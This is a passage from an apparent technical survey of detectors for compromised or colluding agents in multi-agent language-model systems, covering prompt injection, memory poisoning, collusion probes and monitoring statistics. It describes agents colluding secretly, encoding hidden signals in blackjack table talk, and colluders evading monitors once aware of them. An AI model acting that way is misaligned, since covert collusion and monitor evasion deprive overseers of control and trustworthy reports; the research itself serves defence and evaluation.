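Researchers were measuring this loss long before AI agents existed. In 1998, DARPA, a US defense research agency, backed a blind test of intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. Six research groups received seven weeks of simulated traffic containing attacks, then ran their systems on two more weeks that also contained new types of attack. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of the old attacks. They missed about half of the new attacks that put a machine out of service or let an outsider into it. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues), which covers a repeat of the test with 58 types of attack, also reports poor accuracy on attacks the systems hadn't seen before.

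These results are only loosely comparable with a learned detector's, because some of the systems used hand-written rules. The new attacks may also have been harder to detect than the old ones for reasons other than being new. To measure how much novelty itself reduces detection, researchers need to test a detector on the same failures twice, once with examples of them in the training data and once without.

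### The same attack, with and without training examples

An experiment on groups of language agents comes close to this. It uses *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a supervised detector built to find agents that an attacker has compromised. After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard turns the agents' messages into vectors and treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and message channels as links. A neural network adjusts each agent's vector based on the agents that send it messages, and a classifier then estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags. The training data come from staged attacks, so the researchers know which agents to label as compromised.

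Wang and colleagues trained the G-Safeguard detector on groups of eight agents and tested it without retraining on groups of 20 to 80. In a group of 65, 51% of agents were giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds without G-Safeguard, compared with 12% with it. After training on groups that used GPT-4o-mini, the detector also worked fairly well on groups that used most other language models.

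Tool attacks, in which the attacker exploits an agent's external tools, were a partial exception. With GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard cut the share of misbehaving agents from 26–48% to about 3–4%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. The detector may have cut off the wrong agents, but the figures don't establish the cause. This defence can apparently fail against a known kind of attack when only the language model changes.

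In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on a different kind of attack from the one it was trained on, which none of the tests above did. They trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's prompt, and tested it on memory attacks, in which the attacker plants false material in an agent's memory. They also tested their own detector, BlindGuard, which trains only on normal runs. They propose it as a replacement for supervised detectors, so they have an interest in the outcome.

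Miao and colleagues had the agents answer multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They connected the agents in a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, or a random network, and always compromised three. The detector flagged the three agents with the highest scores, so it didn't have to detect whether an attack was happening or how many agents were compromised. This makes its task easier than an operator's.

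The table gives the AUROC on memory attacks. In the main comparison, G-Safeguard was trained on labelled examples of attacked agents and served as an upper limit for the other methods. In the transfer test, it was trained only on prompt injection.

| Network | G-Safeguard, main comparison | G-Safeguard, transfer test | BlindGuard, main comparison | BlindGuard, transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
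| Chain | 0.947 | 0.596 | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Tree | 0.938 | 0.604 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| Star | 0.964 | 0.640 | 0.764 | 0.756 |
| Random | 0.956 | 0.604 | 0.756 | 0.782 |

Some of G-Safeguard's fall may come from a change of setting between the two tests. They share the question set, the type of attack and the four network shapes. But the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4o-mini, while Miao and colleagues name no language model for the transfer test, and BlindGuard's scores differ by up to 0.06 between the two. G-Safeguard's fall is much larger, at 0.32 to 0.35, so most of it probably comes from the missing examples.

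### What the fall means in missed agents

Miao and colleagues report AUROC and not recall, but recall can be worked out if each group had eight agents. Suppose a detector that flags three agents catches a share r of the three compromised ones. Its remaining flags, 3(1 − r) on average, fall on the five normal agents. Averaging recall and the share of normal agents left alone, as in the rough AUROC used earlier, gives

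AUROC = 0.2 + 0.8r.

With 60 runs for each network shape, every score in the table then corresponds to a whole number of missed agents, so the researchers very likely calculated the scores this way. The totals for all four shapes are as follows.

| Detector and test | Compromised agents caught, out of 720 | Recall | Normal agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, main comparison | 676 | 94% | 4% |
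| G-Safeguard, transfer test | 370 | 51% | 29% |
| BlindGuard, transfer test | 508 | 71% | 18% |
| Three agents flagged at random | 270 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

G-Safeguard still does better than chance on the unseen attack, but its advantage over chance shrinks by about three quarters. These figures also don't show near misses, because a compromised agent with the fourth-highest score counts the same as one with the lowest. An operator able to flag four agents might catch noticeably more compromised ones.

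The damage didn't rise in proportion to the number of compromised agents missed. After three rounds, attacks on memory succeeded on 5% of agents on average in the main comparison and on 15% in the transfer test, compared with 25% in unprotected groups on GPT-4o-mini. In the transfer test on the random network, the success rate was 13.3% with either detector, even though BlindGuard had a much better AUROC. The damage probably also depends on which agents a detector misses, since a compromised agent with many links can mislead more of the group.

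The two attacks look much alike to a person, because in both an agent argues for a wrong answer to a quiz question. G-Safeguard may transfer poorly between them because an agent with planted instructions tries to persuade the others, while an agent with a poisoned memory repeats false information from its memory as fact. If G-Safeguard learned to recognise persuasion, it would find much less of it in the second case. Miao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

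A simple test scored each agent by how little its message resembled the others', using ready-made text vectors with no further training. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75 on memory attacks with GPT-4o-mini, higher than G-Safeguard scored without examples of those attacks. G-Safeguard builds on similar vectors, so its inputs probably contained much of the same evidence. Training on prompt injection seems to have given that evidence too little weight.

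Training on attacks can still be the better choice overall. G-Safeguard, which was trained on prompt injection, had an average AUROC of 0.997 on those attacks, compared with 0.789 for BlindGuard. On the unseen memory attacks, G-Safeguard averaged 0.611 and BlindGuard 0.764. If these figures held for a mixture of the two kinds of attack, G-Safeguard would rank agents better overall until new kinds made up about 58% of attacks. In Pitre and colleagues' data, only 6.6% of errors fell outside the fine categories, although those were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. An attacker who knows what a detector has seen can make the share of new kinds much higher.

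G-Safeguard appears to have performed better when the attack changed less. In a variation on prompt injection, one compromised agent said something irrelevant to attract the detector's attention while its partners quietly promoted the wrong answer. With G-Safeguard running, this decoy attack succeeded on 20% to 21% of agents after three rounds, compared with about 19% for ordinary prompt injection. But the decoy attack was weaker than ordinary prompt injection against unprotected groups, and Miao and colleagues give no AUROC for this test, so the result is only modest evidence that the detector transfers to the new attack.

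### From committees to a card table

NARCBench, Rose and colleagues' collusion benchmark, involves much larger changes of task. Its training data come from 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and cybersecurity. In each, four agents discuss a choice between two options and then vote. Rose and colleagues ran each scenario twice, once with only honest agents and once with two agents instructed to collude. The colluders made a plan in a private channel, then tried to steer the vote without revealing that they were working together.

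The researchers recorded activations inside the language model for each agent and fitted a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents. The fitted weights define a direction among the activations, and an agent's position along it is that agent's suspicion score. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of turning the results for four agents into one number for the run:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest of the four scores.
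- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- Asymmetry Probe feeds four summary figures, such as the range and variance of the scores, into a second classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and feeds a compressed version of their full activations into a classifier.
- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

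When the researchers left one field at a time out of training and tested on it, AUROC reached 1.00 for all four language models. Those tests changed only the subject of the discussion.

The harder tests use tasks absent from the training data. One test covers six types of sabotage or manipulation: approving bad code, tampering with an automated software pipeline, planting false documents in a knowledge base, inflating a share price, slanting research on policy, and slanting the news. It has 72 runs, half of them without collusion. In the other test, a card counter and a partner who places large bets sit at a blackjack table with two honest agents. The counter and partner agree on a code beforehand, which the counter then uses to signal the state of the deck through ordinary table talk. Each of the 20 colluding games uses a code that the agents invented, and there are 20 honest games for comparison.

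The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack. For one model, Llama 3.1 70B, Rose and colleagues also report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Activation Alignment had a recall of 1.00 on blackjack, while the best method on the sabotage tasks, Deception Split, had a recall of 0.38.

These samples are too small to reliably measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 36 honest runs, a single false alarm is a rate of 2.8%, so meeting the 1% target means setting the threshold above every honest run's score. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 36 honest runs. The perfect recall on blackjack is also uncertain, because a detector with a true recall of 86% would catch all 20 colluding games about 5% of the time.

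It is also debatable how much of the perfect blackjack result comes from learning. Activation Alignment uses no weights fitted to the committee runs. It compares the agents' activations with each other, and Rose and colleagues suggest that encoding and decoding a hidden message changes how agents process the same text. But they report that all five methods did well on blackjack, including those that depend on the direction learned from committees, so the learned direction does transfer, even if the perfect result isn't the best evidence for it.

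The recall of 0.38 is harder to interpret because Rose and colleagues don't compare it with the recall of a probe trained on the sabotage tasks themselves. If such a probe also had a recall of about 0.4, the tasks would just be difficult, and novelty would explain almost none of the misses. If it had a recall of 0.95, novelty would explain most of them. The DARPA results leave the same question open.

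### Collusion that nobody requested

In every NARCBench task, the colluding agents are instructed to collude, so Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on a version of Shi, Zhang and Yang's peer-review experiment, where nobody tells the two agents to approve work they can't check. The researchers ran 48 ten-round trials with Qwen3 models. At least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds.

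| Method | AUROC on uninstructed collusion |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

The three methods at chance level reduce each agent to a position along the learned direction. The two that use full activations kept some signal. This suggests that the activations contained some evidence of what was happening, but that the direction learned from instructed colluders did not capture it.

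An AUROC of 0.73 would be weak in practice. If the scores for collusive and honest rounds followed bell curves of equal width, recall would be about 34% at a false-alarm rate of 10% and about 7% at 1%. These recall figures are only illustrative, because Rose and colleagues don't report recall for this test.

They also caution that some of the agents in the 229 rounds may have approved unchecked work through poor judgement, without intending to collude. A collusion probe should not flag those rounds, but each one it left unflagged would count as a miss. The low scores may therefore exaggerate the failure, though it is unclear by how much.

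The group size also changed, from four agents to two. Deception Split was designed to find two colluders among four agents, and if everyone is colluding, it has no other agents to compare them with. That can't be the whole explanation, because Peak Suspicion needs only one agent with a high score and also did no better than chance.

### Why some transfers work

Both experiments support the earlier point that people can misjudge what is new. The probes did better on the card game than on the discussion about slanting the news, even though the card game is less like a committee vote. G-Safeguard lost most of its advantage between prompt injection and memory attacks, even though both produced wrong answers to the same quiz questions in the same kinds of network.

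Detection may depend more on whether the cause of the signal in training is also present in the new failure. The blackjack colluders, like those on the committees, had instructions to collude, a private channel for planning and a secret to keep from two honest agents. The agents that approved each other's unchecked work had no such instructions. Memory attacks similarly lack the planted instructions that accompany prompt injection. This hypothesis would explain the results, but it is based on a handful of comparisons, most of which changed several things at once.

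The blackjack result refutes the claim that learned detectors cannot catch any new kind of failure. Under a broad classification, collusion at a card table isn't a new kind, because the training data already contained collusion. But an equally broad classification would group prompt injection and memory attacks together as "a compromised agent misleads the others", and G-Safeguard would then have failed badly on a known kind.

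The detector's own results also can't settle what counts as new. For counting failures, it was useful to treat two of them as one kind if training a detector on one enables it to catch the other. Under that rule, no detector could catch a new kind, because catching it would show that it wasn't new. The claim that detectors miss new kinds of failure can be tested only if someone sorts the failures before seeing the results. Probes trained only on committee votes caught a code hidden in table talk, which was a new kind of failure for them when sorted by mechanism.

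An operator still doesn't know which kind of transfer the next failure will require, and the best method depends on that. Deception Split worked best on the sabotage tasks with Llama but did no better than chance on uninstructed collusion with Qwen3.

A more controlled experiment could show whether the instruction explains the difference. Researchers could take the two agents who review each other's work, add an explicit instruction to collude in half of the trials, and leave everything else unchanged. If the existing probes caught the instructed pairs and missed the others, they would be responding mainly to the instruction. Training new probes on uninstructed collusion in one task and testing them on another task would show whether a more general signal exists.

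## How can good test scores hide missed failures?

A detector can get a near-perfect test score because the failures in the test contain a clue that other failures lack. In Rose and colleagues' main tests, that clue could have been the instruction to collude, which every colluder and no honest agent received. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that receive the instruction but refuse it.

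The experiments used the 50 committee scenarios from NARCBench and 36 more written for the paper, in which a review board decides whether to accept a flawed code change. The paper reports 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review runs, although the committee runs in its main comparison add up to 2,900. In each run, a group of agents discusses two options over four rounds and then votes. The evidence supports one option, and colluders receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the other, the target, without anyone noticing. If there are at least two colluders, they also get a private channel.

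The agents who refuse, called decliners, get the same instruction and the same invitation to plot, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to take part. Other honest agents coordinate privately for a good reason, or openly state a preference for the target. All these agents count as normal, so a detector that responds only to secrecy or a private instruction will raise false alarms.

### Clues that only the test contains

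The vote is the most obvious clue because collusion counts as successful if every colluder votes for the target. A detector that scores the run after the vote therefore has the answer in its data. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. For language models that read the public discussion, AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Testing only on successful collusion also leaves out the 588 of 1,000 committee attempts that failed, which an operator would still want to know about.

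The instruction is a less obvious clue. A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46, about chance). They then trained a stronger probe, using decliners and the other honest agents as examples of normal behaviour. Before the vote, it caught 86% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00.

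The probe's apparent success could have come from responding to the extra sentence in the decliners' prompts. The researchers therefore deleted the instruction and the private messages, then recorded the model's activations again for the same public messages.

| Task and model | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.75 |
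| Committee, Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Committee, Mistral-Small-24B | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Part of the fall may occur because the deletion gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on. But other results also suggest that the probe responds to the instruction itself. In some runs, the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, yet the probe flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 5% of runs with decliners. When the probe monitored discussions live, the alarm usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived.

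Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in AcMAS, a detector from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*. AcMAS averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations differ too much from that average. Xu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.94 when agents take turns in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they don't. The code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 76% of agents that coordinated for honest reasons. One could defend flagging decliners, since an operator may want to know about a malicious instruction even if the agent refuses it, but flagging honest coordination is harder to defend.

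Comparisons between detectors can also mislead. The best monitor that read only the public discussion caught 25% of attempts, while the probe caught 86%. To find out how much evidence the discussion contained, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. It caught only 5%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The classifier caught none of these, while the probe caught 77%. The text monitors may therefore have done badly mainly because the discussion held little evidence, whereas the instruction affected the activations that the probe used. Most of these silent attempts failed, though, so missing them is less harmful than the 57% figure suggests.

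### Can a probe detect the decision to collude?

There is some evidence that a probe can detect collusion without relying on the instruction to collude. In another 900 runs, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents that instruction but told them the decision was theirs. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate these groups can't rely on the instruction, because both received it. When tested on the original colluders and decliners with the instruction deleted, this probe had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the stronger probe described above. Even the best version still caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and training on more agents who had joined in didn't help.

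The researchers also trained the goal into the model's weights by fine-tuning one copy on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed. They fine-tuned another copy on honest agents' replies. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, although nothing in their prompts mentioned collusion. The stronger probe separated these agents from agents running on the honest copy with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

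This is a success on a kind of agent absent from the probe's training data. But at the threshold set on the earlier runs, the probe flagged every run with the planted goal and also raised false alarms on 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in either comparison, but caught only 14% of the runs with the planted goal. The test covered only ten scenarios. The replies used for fine-tuning also came from agents that had received the instruction, so the probe may have detected some trace of those replies instead of the goal.

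Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting a collusive goal that an agent holds and hasn't refused, whether the goal comes from a prompt or from training. If so, the probes could be useful against an agent that an attacker has hijacked through a hidden instruction, but much less useful for failures that arise without an instruction or a planted goal.

The stronger probe scored an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, on runs from Shi, Zhang and Yang's peer-review experiment, where nobody told the agents to collude. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents in those runs discussed their pacts openly. Agents in Rose and colleagues' own trials of the experiment almost never discussed pacts openly, so an operator can't rely on that happening. Miscoordination is even further from the training data. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle had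 no secret plan or harmful goal, so a probe for collusive goals would have had nothing to detect.

### High AUROC, low recall

Even when a test contains no misleading clues, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many failures at the threshold an operator uses. Suppose the scores of normal runs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of failures follow the same curve with an average of 3. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose a change in the agents' behaviour lowers every score by 1.

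| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Recall at a threshold of 2.33 | 75% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.04% |

The ranking is the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but the detector now misses most failures. Das and colleagues found this pattern in colluding agents that knew about the probe. In a similar test by Mohsin and Rahman, recall fell from 87% to 71% when agents learned that someone was monitoring them, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade the monitor. False alarms almost disappeared. Recall fell mostly because scores fell in general, and resetting the threshold restored much of the lost recall.

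If a few normal runs score higher than every failure, resetting the threshold can't catch any failures without also flagging those runs. If 5% of normal runs score above every failure and the other 95% score below every failure, AUROC is 0.95. But at any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 5%, recall is zero.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the result of a tool call. Each test case consisted of ten attempts, and the probe's AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922. Gao set the threshold in advance so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and therefore does not draw a firm conclusion from the result.

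The example also shows why false alarms are a particular problem for groups of agents. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a case with ten attempts has a 40% chance of at least one. A run with ten agents, each scored separately, has the same problem. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% per run, the operator has to raise the threshold, which lowers recall.

Recall can be low at even higher AUROCs. In a test on system logs, *RankShift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.983 but a recall of 21.3% at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms.

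### How much do zero misses prove?

Suppose a detector catches every failure in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In the exact figures from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the bound falls below 10% after 29 trials without a failure, below 1% after 299, and below 0.1% after 2,995.

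These bounds apply to further cases from the same source. To predict whether a detector will catch the next new kind of failure, we need n to be the number of kinds held out of training, not the number of runs. A thousand runs of one kind may all have the same result, because the detector either has a feature that reveals that kind or it doesn't.

| Test with no misses | Upper bound for more runs of the same kinds | Upper bound for a new kind |
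|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs, 1,000 of each of 3 kinds | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30 runs, 1 of each of 30 kinds | 9.5% | 9.5% |

An operator therefore learns much more about new kinds of failure from the 30 runs than from the 3,000. (For three kinds, the shortcut 3/n gives 100%, so the table uses the exact formula.) Both bounds in the right-hand column assume that the held-out kinds and the next new kind are random draws from the same source. If engineers chose 30 kinds that were easy to stage, the true miss rate could be much higher than 9.5%.

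A thousand runs of one kind of failure are worth more than a single run if the detector catches some of them and misses others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 1,000 runs of each of three kinds and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 30 independent runs. With a correlation of 1, they count as three. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide. It is also hard to apply here, because the results of a test without misses don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation.

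A developer can make the upper bound on an error rate look better just by counting in smaller units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of AI evaluation, recorded no false detections across 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Splitting the components by operating regime produced 54 units and a bound of 5.4%. The study bases its safety claim on the first figure and uses the second only as description. It also cautions that neither bound covers classes of component absent from the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that repeated attempts at one task can't simply be counted as independent trials.

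By this standard, the existing experiments on collusion are small. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on six types of sabotage and one card game. Even if a probe had caught every case, seven kinds would give an upper bound of 35%. Mohsin and Rahman took the useful precaution of always testing their main probes on scenarios and wordings absent from training, but their 1,000 committee attempts are all examples of one kind, instructed collusion.

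### A test for new kinds of failure

A better test starts by sorting the failures into kinds before anyone sees a detector's results. Engineers then hold out whole kinds, without using them to train the detector, choose features or set the threshold. If a detector missed none of Pitre and colleagues' 26 fine categories, the upper bound on the share of new kinds it would miss would be about 11%. But many of their runs have several labels, so holding out the most common category would remove 62% of the failed runs. Engineers with few kinds can hold out one at a time and retrain, but the bound is then only approximate, because each round tests a slightly different detector and the detectors' training data overlap.

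The detector should score each run before the outcome appears in the trace, while an alarm could still prevent harm. For a pact between purchasing agents, that means before the payment goes through. The test should include failed attempts, since these are also signs of trouble.

The normal runs need to include near misses, where the circumstances of a failure are present but the failure doesn't happen. For the purchasing pact, these could be runs where agents approve each other's purchases after checking them properly, and runs where agents reject a proposed pact. Engineers should also check how well a trivial detector does. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, a classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC was only 0.542 when it had to separate colluders from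 agents who had declined to collude.

Engineers should set the threshold before the test, using normal runs kept out of training. Gao calculates that certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent normal cases. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%. These runs also have to resemble the ones the detector will monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Because the researchers had set one detector's threshold on a curated collection, the detector flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users instead of the intended 5%. Engineers should therefore also measure the false-alarm rate on fresh normal runs during the test and report it next to recall.

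Finally, the results should give recall separately for each kind of failure. A detector that catches every run of 29 kinds and none of the thirtieth has an average recall of 97%, and readers need the separate figures to see which kind it misses. A single AUROC for all runs depends on the mix of cases in the test. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines how a change in that mix can reverse the ranking of two detectors, even if their scores within each group stay the same. Engineers also need to repeat the whole test after retraining, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that improving detection of one family of jailbreaks could worsen detection of others.

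## Does learning normal behaviour solve the problem?

Because anomaly detectors train only on normal runs, a failure doesn't have to resemble any earlier one to raise an alarm. That makes these detectors an obvious answer to new kinds of failure. But they solve the problem only if four things are true:

- A model can learn what normal running looks like.
- Failures depart from normal running.
- The departure shows in the features the detector uses.
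- People can cope with the false alarms.

A model can probably learn a system's normal behaviour if the system doesn't change much. The other conditions hold for only some failures, and false alarms may be the hardest problem.

### Learning what is normal

LumiMAS, the monitoring system that follows a whole group of agents, uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal runs rebuilds similar runs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score. Solomon and colleagues trained one autoencoder on measurements such as running time and token counts, a second on vectors representing the agents' text, and a third on the compressed output of the other two. They simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each of their applications, including a trip planner and a real-estate team.

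What the model has learned can go out of date. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool made retraining necessary, while rewording tasks without changing their meaning usually didn't. Retraining took less than five minutes on a graphics processor, but the operator needs enough new runs and has to know that they are normal.

Learning normal behaviour is difficult when the training runs contain failures that nobody noticed. If an operator had trained an anomaly detector on the runs from Shi, Zhang and Yang's peer-review experiment without noticing the pacts, the detector would have learned that approving unchecked work is normal. Keeping only the runs with good results doesn't necessarily help, since an agent that cheats on a test can still get a passing score.

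### Following the flow of successful runs

Even with clean training data, a failure has to differ from normal running somewhere. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, look for the step where a run leaves the path that successful runs follow. Their method, OAT, works like this:

1. A language model processes the run. OAT averages the model's activations over each step's text and reduces the result to 64 numbers.
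2. OAT draws a smooth curve through these points, from the user's request to the last step.
3. A small neural network learns how a hidden state should change as it moves along the curve, so that it can reproduce the points of successful runs.
4. In a failed run, each step's score is the squared distance between its actual point and the one the network produces.

Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on about 80% of 103 successful runs from a benchmark of single agents using tools. OAT separated faulty steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.63 on failed runs from the same benchmark and 0.76 on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs. GPT-5 scored only 0.52 and 0.58 when asked to find the faulty steps, so OAT does well for such a small model.

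But OAT starts from a run already known to have failed. The experiments don't test whether it can tell a failed run from a successful one, and its usual threshold wouldn't suit that job. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that about 20% of steps in successful runs would exceed it. A successful run with 20 steps would have four flagged steps on average, so nearly every run would raise an alarm if one flagged step were enough.

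A newer method, SOAP, locates errors better by learning from failures (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, October 2026). It starts with failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Most steps in these runs are ordinary. SOAP finds the main directions along which the steps' activations vary, and gives high scores to steps that extend unusually little along a selected set of them. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, it picked the decisive step in 47.6% of runs, compared with 16.7% for OAT using the same language model. On a larger benchmark, the gap was much smaller, at 61.8% to 56.5%.

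SOAP relies on some labels, because the researchers chose its settings using runs with marked errors. Its failed runs also came from the same benchmarks as the test runs. The comparison therefore gives little indication of how well SOAP would locate a new kind of error.

### When every step looks normal

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues note that the strangest step in a failed run is often not the one that caused the failure. For example, an agent may enter a plausible but wrong value into a tool, get error messages, and retry several times without success. The last retry then looks very odd, even though the original mistake looked ordinary. SOAP deals with this by passing part of each step's score back to the earlier steps that step draws on. A strange retry may be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, provided the retry comes before any harm.

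Some failures involve no unusual steps. In the pact between purchasing agents, every request, approval and payment can look ordinary, and only the relationship between the two agents is unusual.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, look for such relationships inside the language model. They use a technique that turns a model's activations into a list of words it is disposed to produce, whether or not it does. In committee discussions run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86% of colluders had a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse on this list just before replying. When the same agents received honest instructions, 33% also had such a word, so looking for suspicious words alone would cause many false alarms. The researchers drew up the word groups from the colluders' own lists, so the real gap may be smaller.

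Their detector, J-PACT, has no list of suspicious words. It looks for any concept that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. J-PACT first describes each agent's activations as a weighted mixture of words and converts the weights into shares. For each word, it takes the geometric mean of the two agents' shares, then subtracts the average of the same measure between these two agents and the others. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Here is an invented example with four agents:

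| Word | A | B | C | D | Sharing between A and B | Average sharing with C and D | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secret | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| budget | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

All four agents are discussing the budget, so the word "budget" doesn't count against any of them. J-PACT averages the contrasts over the words the pair has particularly in common, over the model's layers and over the rounds observed. The highest-scoring pair determines the run's score.

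Molinari and Bettineschi tested J-PACT on Rose and colleagues' benchmark, using four language models. The table gives the average AUROC for J-PACT and for supervised probes trained on labelled committee runs.

| Test | J-PACT | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| Committees from fields held out of the probes' training | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Hidden signals at blackjack | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Sabotage tasks in which agents have different roles | 0.519 | 0.729 |

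The blackjack result is impressive because the agents hide their signals in ordinary table talk and J-PACT had no examples of collusion to learn from. But J-PACT may be responding to the colluders' shared instruction rather than to the collusion itself. A test that includes agents that were told to collude but declined, like Mohsin and Rahman's, would be a useful check.

J-PACT performed close to chance on the sabotage tasks. It relies on honest agents being interchangeable, so that only collusion gives a pair something distinctive in common. That assumption fails when three agents review code and a fourth writes it, because two honest reviewers share concepts that the developer doesn't. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in these tasks, but it reached 0.781 on the committees after a single round, so the lack of observations probably doesn't fully explain the result.

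This is a serious limitation, since dividing work into roles is one of the main reasons to use several agents. J-PACT also needs access to the activations, and all the agents have to run on the same model.

### Does the departure show in the features?

Miao and colleagues' BlindGuard, the anomaly detector that kept most of its accuracy on memory attacks when G-Safeguard didn't, compares agents by their messages. It turns each message into a vector with a ready-made text encoder. It describes each agent by joining three vectors: the agent's own, the average for the agents whose messages it receives, and the average for the whole group. A small network compresses the result.

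The network needs examples to contrast with normal agents, so Miao and colleagues make artificial anomalies. They pick some agents in normal runs and shift each one's vector in a random direction by 0.8 times its length. Training makes normal agents similar to one another and different from the altered ones. In use, BlindGuard gives higher scores to agents that are less similar to the rest on average, and cuts the links of the three with the highest scores.

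The artificial noise stands in for failure, and the detector's performance depends on its size. In one test with planted instructions, AUROC was 0.75 at the usual size, 0.52 when the noise was very small, and 0.63 when it was very large. An operator with no examples of attacks couldn't use such scores to choose the size. But anything from 0.3 to 0.8 worked about equally well, so a sensible guess might be enough.

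BlindGuard's AUROC on the main attack tests ranges from 0.596, for instructions to give wrong answers to maths problems, to 0.938, for attacks through external tools. If each group had eight agents, these scores correspond to catching between about 49% and 92% of the compromised agents, compared with 37.5% by chance. The scores don't include a false-alarm rate for clean runs. If BlindGuard always flagged three agents, it would cut off three innocent ones in each clean run. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, but for that version they report how far the attacks spread, not how many clean agents it flagged.

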